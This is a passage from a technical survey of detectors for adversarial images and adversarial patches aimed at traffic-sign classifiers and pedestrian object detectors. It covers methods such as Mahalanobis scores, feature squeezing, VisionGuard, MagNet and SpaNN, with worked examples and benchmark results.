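If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated local dimension is 1.7, but if they lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. Ma and his co-authors found higher values around adversarial examples. A likely reason is that clean features lie on a low-dimensional surface, while an attack can push an image off it in many directions. Their detector computes the estimate at each layer and trains a classifier on the results, which again requires attacked images.

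Both methods keep clean examples for comparison. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaces them with a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The squared distance to a class is

M_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class, g(x) = min_c M_c(x). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. It also accounts for correlation, so a combination of values can be suspicious even if each value is ordinary.

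A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that the stop-sign class has mean (4, 3), the speed-limit class has mean (10, 6), and the shared covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [2 1; 1 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2],

with a semicolon separating the rows. For a difference (a, b) from a class mean, the squared distance works out as a² − 2ab + 2b².

- Image A has features (6, 4). It differs from the stop-sign mean by (2, 1), which gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. It differs from the speed-limit mean by (−4, −2), which gives 16 − 16 + 8 = 8. Its anomaly score is 2.
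- Image B has features (6, 2). The differences are (2, −1) and (−4, −4), which give 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 and 16 − 32 + 32 = 16. Its anomaly score is 10.

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of clean images lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99 of their class mean. With this threshold, the detector accepts image A and flags image B, although both are about 2.24 from the stop-sign mean in ordinary distance. It flags B because the two features normally rise together, but in B one is high and the other is low. Real features are only roughly Gaussian, so a developer should set the threshold on held-out clean images instead.

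Lee and colleagues compute this score at several layers and combine the results with logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights are learned from labelled clean and attacked images. They also shift each input slightly toward its nearest class, which separates clean images from others more clearly but requires a backward pass through the network.

Gasimov (2026) tested the method on traffic signs in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The tests used six classifiers, four datasets and the attacks FGSM, PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 on the German benchmark GTSRB, and between 0.75 and 0.95 on DFG, a Slovenian dataset with 200 classes.

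Detectors that rely on the model's confidence did much worse in some of the same tests. For PGD attacks on a ResNet18 with synthetic signs, treating low confidence as evidence of an attack gave an AUC of 0.19, compared with 0.99 for the Mahalanobis distance. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the classifier was usually more confident about attacked images than clean ones.

### Predicting one layer from another

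Distance scores treat each layer separately. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data through Nonuniform Impact on Network Layers* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) instead uses the relationship between layers. An attack has to change the network's output while barely changing the image, so its effect is small in the early layers and grows towards the output.

The detector uses a small regression network r, trained only on clean images, to predict the deep activations b(x) from the early activations a(x). The anomaly score is the prediction error ‖r(a(x)) − b(x)‖², which should be small for a clean image. For an attacked stop sign, the early activations still resemble those of a stop sign, so r predicts stop-sign features, but the actual deep activations are closer to those of, for example, a speed-limit sign.

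Mumcu and Yilmaz report that the method detects attacks effectively on image, video and audio models and is fast enough for real-time use. It adds little computation because the protected model already computes both sets of activations. If each has 512 values and r has one hidden layer of 512 units, a prediction takes about half a million multiplications, well under 1% of the work of the ResNet18 in Gasimov's measurements. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also detects attacks through inconsistency between layers and aims for minimal overhead.

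An attacker who knows about the regression network can try to keep the early and deep activations consistent, just as they can steer features towards a class mean or a dense region.

### Likelihood scores on traffic signs

Gasimov's own detector estimates how probable an image is under a model of clean traffic signs. It uses a normalizing flow, a network g that converts an image into values z = g(x) following a standard Gaussian distribution. Because every step is reversible, the flow gives an exact likelihood:

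log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|.

The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. To keep the determinant easy to compute, many of the steps in g split the values into two halves and use one half to compute a scale and shift for the other. The anomaly score is −log p(x), so improbable images score high.

The thesis compares an input-only flow, which takes the image's three colour channels, with a joint flow, which also takes feature maps from a hidden layer of the classifier. These maps are enlarged to the size of the image and stacked on the colour channels. Gasimov expected them to reveal attacks that leave the pixel statistics looking normal, but concludes that adding the feature maps made detection worse.

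The thesis gives two reasons. A successful attack pushes the deep features towards those of the wrong class, so they look plausible and the flow assigns a higher likelihood. The features also add many dimensions, so the same number of training images covers the space much more thinly. The input-only flow avoids both problems. The attacks' objective does not preserve the normal relationships between neighbouring pixels, so the noise makes the image improbable even when its deep features look natural.

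The measurements support this conclusion only for deeper layers. In all six classifiers, detection worsened as the features came from later layers. With first-layer features, however, the joint flow had a higher AUC than the input-only flow in 39 of 72 comparisons: 15 of 18 on the American dataset LISA, 15 of 18 on DFG, 9 of 18 on the synthetic set and none of the 18 on GTSRB. Against APGD on DFG, its AUC averaged 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the input-only flow.

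The first explanation is also incomplete. The distance to the 20th-nearest clean image in the last hidden layer gave AUCs of 0.89 to 0.95 against APGD on GTSRB, which would not happen if attacked images had deep features just like those of the wrong class. The flow may have failed to detect the remaining difference because it had to model many other dimensions at once. Regression between layers is an easier task because it models only how one set of features depends on another.

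The case for the input-only flow is much stronger on speed. On a GPU, it added 0.3 milliseconds per sign to every classifier. The joint flow added between 3 and 22 milliseconds, even with first-layer features. For ResNet18, it added 10.4 milliseconds, about 35 times as much as the input-only flow.

All the attacks in the thesis could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, which makes the noise easier to detect. Gasimov did not test adaptive attacks or patches. A sticker leaves most of the sign's pixels normal, so an input-only flow could miss it. Gasimov suggests that the joint design might be better at detecting stickers.

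### Storage and computation

The figures below assume a classifier with ten classes, 50,000 clean training images and 512 features in the chosen layer, with each number stored in four bytes. They exclude the protected model's forward pass.

| Method | What it stores | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Mean image and component matrix, 38 MB for 32 × 32 colour images | Up to 9.4 million multiplications |
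| Image statistics | Weights of a small classifier | Local averages and contrasts, then curve fitting |
| MMD test | Reference images or their features | Similarities between all pairs, then reshuffling, once per batch |
| USAD | Features and covariance matrices of 50 to 100 reference images | 200 extra forward passes per new image, then a batch test |
| Kernel density | Features of all training images, 102 MB | Distances to the 5,000 images of the predicted class, 2.6 million multiplications |
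| LID with 100 references | Reference features, 0.2 MB per layer | 100 distances per layer |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ten means and one inverse covariance matrix, 1.1 MB per layer | About 0.3 million multiplications per layer |
| Layer regression | Weights of the regression network, 2.1 MB with 512 hidden units | About 0.5 million multiplications |
| Input-only flow | Weights of the flow | About 29 million operations per traffic sign in Gasimov's test |

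Kernel density needs more memory as the training set grows, while the Mahalanobis detector's storage depends only on the number of classes and features. The Mahalanobis figure is for a detector that transforms the features once with a matrix computed from Σ⁻¹, then measures ordinary distances to the transformed means. Evaluating the full formula for each of the ten classes would take nearly ten times as many multiplications. Adding Lee and colleagues' input nudge would take far more computation than either detector, because it requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the protected model for every image.

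## Comparing predictions on altered or reconstructed copies

A classifier that recognises a stop sign usually still recognises it after a mild change to the image, such as a slight blur. Predictions on adversarial examples are often less stable, because the attack tuned the pixels of one exact image. A detector can therefore run the protected model on both the input and an altered copy, and use the difference between the outputs as the anomaly score. The builder needs clean images to set the threshold, but no adversarial examples or access to hidden layers. The main overhead is the extra forward passes. The results below come from static attacks.

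### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, altered the image with three simple filters, which they call squeezers:

- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to fewer levels. For i bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. Four bits leave 16 levels per colour channel instead of 256.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 × 2 pixels. This removes isolated odd pixels but keeps edges sharp.
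- **Non-local means** searches a wider area for patches that resemble each other and averages them, which cancels noise.

If p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and sⱼ(x) is the image after squeezer j, the anomaly score is

g(x) = maxⱼ ‖p(x) − p(sⱼ(x))‖₁.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two vectors and lies between 0 and 2. Xu and his co-authors take the maximum because each squeezer undoes different attacks. For example, median smoothing works well against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but rounding does not. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceed it.

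In the following example, the three probabilities are for a stop sign, a speed-limit sign and a yield sign.

| | Clean stop sign | Attacked stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) |
| After rounding | (0.88, 0.07, 0.05), distance 0.04 | (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), distance 0.30 |
| After median smoothing | (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), distance 0.20 | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), distance 1.40 |
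| Anomaly score | 0.20 | 1.40 |

At the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the detector accepts the clean image and flags the attacked one. Rounding alone would have missed the attack. A changed label is not enough to trigger an alarm, because a distance of 1.14 requires 57% of the probability to move between classes. For example, an output that shifts from (0.40, 0.60, 0) to (0.60, 0.40, 0) changes the label but scores only 0.40.

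The best combinations gave these results on adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages cover nine to eleven attacks per dataset, and detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of examples from every version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 21% from FGSM and 55% from the basic iterative method. The attacks that need the least computation were therefore the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect that the squeezers cannot undo the larger perturbations these attacks make.

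*A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert, 2019) tested feature squeezing on German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing with rounding and median smoothing detected the Carlini-Wagner attack with an AUC of 0.97 on the signs but 0.82 on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was only 77% accurate.

Their own detector joins the output vectors from the altered copies into one long vector and measures the angle between it and the average for clean training images of the predicted class. The AUC rose to 0.998 on the signs and 0.97 on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average confidence of only 45%, so little probability could shift to other classes, and the new score uses the output on the unaltered image only to choose the class. Against a strong FGSM attack on the signs, both detectors had an AUC of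 about 0.74.

### VisionGuard on photographs and traffic signs

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, cut the number of altered copies to one. Their detector, also called VisionGuard, compresses the image lightly as a JPEG file and compares the output p on the original with the output q on the copy:

g(x) = min( KL(p‖q), KL(q‖p) ), with KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical outputs and grows as they become more different. It depends on the order of its arguments, so VisionGuard takes the smaller of the two values. For the median-smoothed copies in the table above, the score is 0.04 for the clean sign and 1.27 for the attacked one.

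On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with a JPEG quality of 92, VisionGuard's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.998 for ten settings of FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Kernel density estimation, which had matched or beaten VisionGuard in most tests on CIFAR-10, did no better than guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with others, because Kantaros et al. counted as adversarial both attacked images that failed to fool the classifier and clean images that it got wrong. The classifier misclassified about a quarter of clean ImageNet images, so part of the score reflects how well VisionGuard finds ordinary mistakes.

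Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, then tested VisionGuard on real stickers. They placed black and white stickers on American stop, yield and speed-limit signs and photographed them in varying light and from different distances and angles. Their dataset, AdvNet, has 2,645 clean and 4,007 attacked images. JPEG compression worked poorly here, with an AUC of 0.66 for a classifier of American signs. Brightening the image raised the AUC to 0.89 because it fades black stickers. At a threshold of 0.43, VisionGuard caught 80% of the attacked signs but also flagged 19% of the clean ones.

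The same threshold made no errors on frames from a car approaching a stop sign at up to 20 miles an hour. That test had only 33 clean and 42 attacked frames, and they were probably easy to separate, since kernel density estimation also reached an AUC of 0.996 on them. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur and Kantaros, 2023) later added majority voting over successive frames.

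On a 2.4 GHz server processor, VisionGuard took 0.018 seconds per traffic sign and 0.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Kantaros and colleagues conclude that it is fast enough for cars and could check every twelfth frame from a camera running at 55 frames a second. That estimate is too pessimistic, because at 0.08 seconds per image the detector can process 12.5 images a second, or about every fifth frame. This is still slow for a system that must examine every frame, and a frame with several signs needs several checks if the classifier handles each sign separately.

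VisionGuard did not react to random noise. When Kantaros and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean images, the AUC for telling noisy images from clean ones was between 0.45 and 0.55, so noise should cause few extra false alarms. They did not test dust on the lens, which blurs or covers whole regions of the image, but they extend their conclusion to it.

### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

Instead of a fixed filter, Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on clean images to minimise the squared difference between the input x and the reconstruction A(x). An autoencoder trained this way should reproduce clean images well and lose details that clean images rarely contain, including adversarial noise. MagNet derives two anomaly scores from it:

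- The reconstruction error ‖x − A(x)‖ measures how much of the image the autoencoder failed to reproduce.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the classifier's outputs p on x and q on A(x). With m = (p + q)/2, it is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Meng and Chen found that comparing outputs was more sensitive to powerful attacks than measuring reconstruction error. A small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error and still change the label. If neither score exceeds its threshold, MagNet classifies the reconstruction instead of the original image. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that this step is meant to correct perturbations too small for the detector to catch.

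Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.3%, MagNet caught only 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%. The order probably reversed because handwritten digits are much easier to rebuild accurately than photographs. Kantaros and colleagues tried to train an autoencoder for ImageNet, but training had not finished after two weeks.

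Reconstruction error also works for networks that do not output classes, such as NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which computes a steering angle directly from a camera image. Hussain and Hong (2023), in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained an autoencoder on normal driving images and flagged any frame whose mean squared reconstruction error exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the detector caught about 93% of frames altered by three black-box attacks, with a false positive rate of about 9%, or nearly three false alarms a second at 30 frames a second.

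Only about 26% of the alarms in these tests were correct. This figure, together with the detection and false positive rates, implies that roughly 3% of the test frames were attacked. Attacked frames would be far rarer on a real road, so nearly every alarm would be false.

The study's other four "attacks" were random noise, so they tested how the detector responds to degraded images rather than adversarial ones. The detector caught only 54.5% of frames at the weakest of five levels of Gaussian noise, but all of them from the third level upwards. Small adversarial perturbations would probably be even harder to detect than the weakest noise. If an attack changes every pixel by 8/255, the mean squared change is 0.001, a fiftieth of the threshold. Unless the attack also disrupts the reconstruction, it can trigger an alarm only on frames that were already close to the threshold.

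### Random noise and dropout

A detector can also add random noise to the copies and measure how the outputs respond. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that noise seldom restores the correct label of an attacked image, but tends to move the raw scores towards the correct class. On a clean image, the scores have no such preferred direction. Their log-odds test looks for this shift:

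1. Run the model on the image x and find the predicted class y.
2. For every other class z, compute the gap between the raw scores, f_z(x) − f_y(x).
3. Add noise to several copies of the image, compute the same gap for each, and average the change from step 2.
4. Subtract the average change for clean images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Flag the image if the result for any z exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

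Suppose an attacked stop sign has a raw score of 4 for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit", a gap of −3. Adding noise changes the average scores to 4.8 and 6.3, so the gap becomes −1.5, a change of 1.5. If the change for clean speed-limit signs averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardised result is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.3 = 4, which would be very unusual for a clean sign. The predicted label is still "speed limit", and with only these two classes the L1 distance between the outputs would be 0.27, far too small for feature squeezing to flag.

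Against PGD, the log-odds test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of adversarial examples on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with false positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it detected at least 99.6%, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. For feature squeezing against PGD, Roth and colleagues cite detection rates of 55% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of about 5%, though on different classifiers. Feature squeezing did better against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, detecting 100% of adversarial examples, compared with 91.6% for the log-odds test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later attackers bypassed the log-odds test with a custom objective.

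Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were on average farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, at an L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This contradicts a common explanation for the results above, which is that adversarial examples lie unusually close to a boundary. USAD's use of noisy copies rests on the same reasoning. Roth and colleagues could instead distinguish attacked images by the direction in which noise moved their scores.

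Dropout puts the randomness inside the network. Developers commonly use it in training, where it switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed the kernel density detector, left dropout on at runtime and ran each image T times. If p₁, …, p_T are the outputs and p̄ is their average, the score is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖pₜ‖₂² − ‖p̄‖₂².

The detection score is the total variance of the class probabilities across repeated runs of the network. It is zero if all runs agree and large if they disagree, as they tend to on adversarial examples. The method needs a network with dropout layers to make the runs differ, although hardware with noisy arithmetic could supply the randomness instead.

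### Forward passes per image

The counts below include the run that the protected model performs anyway.

| Method | Runs of the protected model | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing with three squeezers | 4 | Three filters |
| Class-average variant with two filters | 3 | Two filters and one angle |
| VisionGuard | 2 | JPEG compression or brightening |
| MagNet, reconstruction error | 1 | One autoencoder run |
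| MagNet, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 2 | One autoencoder run |
| DAVE-2 reconstruction detector | 1 | One autoencoder run |
| Log-odds test with N noisy copies | N + 1 | Random noise |
| Dropout with T samples | T + 1 | None |

A processor with spare capacity can run the copies together as a batch, which saves time but needs more memory. Dropout can take less computation than the table suggests, because the layers before the first dropout layer give the same result every time and have to run only once. If dropout occurs only near the output, the extra samples add little computation.

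### How strong the alteration should be

An alteration that is too mild leaves the attack working, and one that is too strong changes the predictions on clean images too. Xu and colleagues' results for single squeezers on CIFAR-10 show both problems. They set each threshold to target a 5% false positive rate, and their classifier was 94.8% accurate on unaltered clean images.

| Squeezer | Accuracy on squeezed clean images | Threshold | Detection rate |
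|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit rounding | 94.6% | 0.33 | 30.9% |
| 4-bit rounding | 93.1% | 0.79 | 44.6% |
| 3-bit rounding | not reported | 1.78 | 40.9% |
| 2-bit rounding | not reported | 1.997 | 2.2% |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.3% | 1.13 | 83.6% |
| 3 × 3 median | not reported | 1.94 | 48.6% |

Five-bit rounding hardly affects clean images, but it caught none of the FGSM examples, which changed pixel values by about 0.016. Five-bit levels are 0.032 apart, so rounding erases such a change in about half of the values and doubles it in the rest, leaving the average change the same. Two-bit rounding, by contrast, changes the output on many clean images almost completely, which pushes the threshold close to the maximum distance of 2 and leaves almost no room for attacked images to score higher.

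The right strength also depends on the images. On MNIST, rounding each pixel to one bit detected 90% of adversarial examples and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.1 percentage points. The digits are nearly black and white, so even a change of 0.3 leaves most pixels on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff.

A transformation that changes predictions more on attacked images does not necessarily detect them better, because it may also change predictions on clean images. In Kantaros and colleagues' ImageNet tests against one Carlini-Wagner attack, the average score of attacked images rose from 0.07 with very light JPEG compression to 0.99 with a 3 × 3 median filter, but the AUC rose only from 0.85 to 0.88. On the traffic signs, the most extreme zoom-out shrank the sign to a few pixels across, and the AUC fell to 0.27 for one classifier and 0.03 for the other because predictions changed more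 on clean signs than on attacked ones.

For stickers, the type of alteration matters more than its strength. A sticker covers many neighbouring pixels, so a small median window or light compression leaves it almost intact, while a filter strong enough to erase it would probably also erase the lettering on the sign. Brightening avoids this problem for black stickers on a red sign, but it would not remove white ones. VisionGuard needs no attacked images for training, but its builder still has to choose the alteration by guessing what the attack will look like.

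## Finding adversarial patches in the camera image

An adversarial patch makes a large change to a small region of the image. Many of the detectors described so far are poorly suited to finding it because they compute one score for the whole image. If a pedestrian's bounding box measures 60 × 150 pixels in a 416 × 416 frame, a patch covering a fifth of the box has 1,800 pixels, about 1% of the frame, so a statistic averaged over the frame hardly changes. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this signal dilution in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, and say that patches are hardest to detect when they are tiny, have irregular outlines or resemble the background.

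Patch attacks usually target object detectors rather than image classifiers. In a hiding attack, a patch on a pedestrian makes the object detector miss the pedestrian, so there is no box, label or confidence score to examine. An appearing attack makes the object detector report an object where there is none. In both cases the patch is still in the image, so patch detectors search the image region by region, and most return a mask of the suspicious pixels. Most of the evidence below comes from photographs of people rather than driving footage.

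### Steep gradients and high entropy

The simplest methods look for properties that optimised patterns tend to have. Naseer, Khan and Porikli, in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), used the steepness of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For an image I with directions a and b, the steepness at a pixel is

√( (∂I/∂a)² + (∂I/∂b)² ).

An adversarial patch has sharp changes in brightness or color across its whole area, while in ordinary scenes such changes occur mostly along thin lines, such as the rim of a sign. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) finds the areas where sharp changes are concentrated and smooths those areas before the image reaches the network. LGS was designed for image classifiers.

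Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of pixels with value v. A window of asphalt with four equally common grey levels has an entropy of 2 bits, and a window with 64 equally common levels has 6 bits. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe the procedure:

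1. Slide a window across the image and record the entropy at each position as a heat map.
2. Keep only the areas above a threshold, which depends on the image itself and on statistics from clean images.
3. Discard scattered fragments.
4. Pass the rest to an autoencoder, trained to reconstruct patch masks, which completes the outline.

Leaves, gravel and dense lettering also have high entropy, so a street scene offers plenty of chances for false alarms.

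### Networks that find patches or rebuild clean images

Segment and Complete (SAC), which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, trains a segmentation network to label every pixel as patch or background. The training includes patches aimed at the network itself, to make it more robust.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retrains the object detector YOLOv5 to recognise a single class, "patch". The detector returns rectangles with confidence scores, and the highest score in the image can serve as the anomaly score. It is designed for naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a dog. During training, an extra loss compares the feature maps of normal images with those of specially aligned versions (*NAPGuard*, supplement). This steers the network towards the high-frequency features that make a patch adversarial. At runtime, a filter suppresses the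 natural-looking content.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, took the opposite approach with NutNet, which models clean images. Like MagNet, it measures an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it does so for separate blocks of the image, so that a patch's error is not averaged over the whole frame. A capable autoencoder may reconstruct patches as well as clean scenes, so Lin and colleagues use a procedure they call destructive training, which is meant to limit the network to reconstructing clean images.

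### Saliency at many thresholds

Several patch detectors look for unusually strong activations in the protected model's early layers, and they need a threshold to define "strong". The best threshold varies with the model and the data, and an attacker who knows it can design a patch that stays just below it. SpaNN, the detector of Byrd Victorica and colleagues, avoids a single threshold:

1. Add up the channels of the protected model's first convolutional layer to get a two-dimensional map M.
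2. For each of 20 thresholds β = 0, 0.05, …, 0.95, mark the positions where Mᵢⱼ ≥ β · max(M).
3. Group adjacent marked positions into clusters, ignoring groups of fewer than four.
4. For each β, record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that average varies between clusters.
5. Feed the resulting 80 numbers to a small network, which outputs an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

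Suppose activations in a clean scene reach 5 and a patch raises the maximum to 10. At β = 0.4, the cutoff is 2 on the clean image, which leaves much of the scene marked. On the attacked image the cutoff is 4, which leaves little marked except the patch. The curves over all the thresholds therefore differ in shape, however many patches there are.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on one patch and tested it on a different, naturalistic one, with YOLOv2 as the protected model. On equal numbers of clean and successfully attacked images from INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, SpaNN was 90.2% accurate. Themis, an earlier detector with fixed activation thresholds, was 87.9% accurate, Jedi 68.9% and NAPGuard 65.9%. The patch fooled YOLOv2 on only 23% of the 288 test photographs, so these figures are based on 66 attacked images. On the larger Pascal VOC set, SpaNN beat Themis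 by a wider margin, 86.1% to 80.5%.

SpaNN's computation per image grows almost linearly with the number of thresholds but does not depend on the number of patches. Ten thresholds were nearly as accurate as twenty. The main drawback is that SpaNN needs retraining for each new setting, because the curves change with the data and especially with the protected model.

### Alarm, masking and filling in

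SpaNN only raises an alarm. The other five methods can also remove the suspected patch and pass the object detector a repaired image. Most of them paint the masked pixels a single colour, usually black, or grey in NutNet's case. Jedi fills the hole from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. The system can also raise an alarm by running the object detector before and after masking and flagging the image if the bounding boxes change, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues did with Jedi. This takes a second forward pass and misses patches that had no effect.

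Masking works because a patch normally covers only part of its target. If the patch takes up a fifth of a pedestrian's bounding box, the object detector can still recognise the person from the rest. But a mask in the wrong place can itself hide a pedestrian.

### The 2025 benchmark

Developers had tested these methods on different patches, sizes and models, so their results were hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defences under the same conditions. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods against eleven object detectors, then applied each to 1,000 photographs from INRIA-Person and COCO, a general photograph collection, to produce 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every person in the photograph carries the patch. The main results cover static attacks with full access to the object detector.

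The measure is average precision (AP) for people. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with a real person's box is at least half the area the two cover together. AP combines the share of people found and the share of boxes that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. A perfect object detector scores 100%.

The table gives results for the nine defences that Zheng and colleagues tested against hiding attacks on all eleven object detectors. The worst case is the lowest AP across those attacks and object detectors.

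| Defence | How it finds patches | Mean AP under attack | Worst case | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | 92.7% |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
| PAD | Regions unlike their surroundings, outlined by a large segmentation model | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | Steep gradients | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
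| Adyolo | Extra "patch" class in a YOLO model | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% |
| SAC | Trained segmenter | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong hidden activations | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model guided by text | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% |

NutNet has the best mean and by far the best worst case, but it doesn't help every object detector. On YOLOv7, which the patches harmed least, it lowered the AP under attack from 65.1% to 63.7%. It also lowered that model's AP on clean images by 8.4 points, so it was probably masking parts of the people or their surroundings. The worst cases in the table leave out some patches, including AdvCloak, which was tested on only two object detectors. AP with SAC was 4.2% against that patch.

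Time per image ranged from 44 milliseconds for SAC to about 30 seconds for PAD. Adyolo took 62 milliseconds, NutNet 71 and Zmask 417. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, so even SAC would fall behind if it processed every frame in turn. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in the time PAD takes to process one image. Running detectors on vehicle computers is harder still, and some newer methods, such as *PatchBlock* (2026), are designed for embedded devices.

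The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, offer provable guarantees, but only up to a limited number and size of patches. In a separate test with one patch, they reached an AP of 68.5% to 71.5%, compared with 85.9% to 87.4% for NutNet and NAPGuard. With three patches, the AP of NutNet and NAPGuard fell by about four to five points.

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defenses on six object detectors against appearing attacks, in which a patch makes the detector report people who aren't there. PAD and NutNet eliminated these false detections, and NAPGuard eliminated nearly all of them. Adyolo barely helped on YOLOv2 and worsened the results on most of the other detectors, because it classified the patch as a person. The supplement also compares black, grey and reconstructed fillings for covering the detected patch. Black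 worked better than grey, but the choice of filling mattered much less than the method used to find the patch.

Zheng and colleagues tested 30 printed patches by photographing them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in different light. LGS and NAPGuard removed the patches effectively. PAD often mistook people for patches, so it did worse than several methods it had beaten on digital images. The attacks weakened with distance, and the AP rose to 85% at 9 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about 0.65 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about the distances at which a driving system must react.

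*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the ranking. It tested five of the same defences on eleven patches. NutNet lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, for eight patches, and the AP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, for ten. PAD raised the AP of Faster R-CNN for every patch. Jing and Wang had an interest in the outcome, because they had helped to develop PAD and were presenting their own new method. But NutNet's results vary too much between the two studies for a developer to choose it without testing it on the intended object detector.

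### Why accurate masks do not guarantee protection

Some earlier studies judged patch defences by how accurately they located the patch. Zheng and colleagues measured this as the number of correctly masked pixels divided by the number of pixels in the patch, the mask or both. NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other method, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

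Defenses with similar location scores can differ widely in AP. Against T-SEA, one of the strongest attacks, PAD and SAC had location scores of 23.9% and 21.2%, but the AP was 73.6% with PAD and 48.8% with SAC. PAD tends to mask too much background, while SAC tends to draw small masks. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers all of it plus 3,000 background pixels removes the attack and scores 1,000/4,000 = 25%. A mask that covers only 250 patch pixels gets the same score, 250/1,000 = 25%, but leaves three-quarters of the patch in place.

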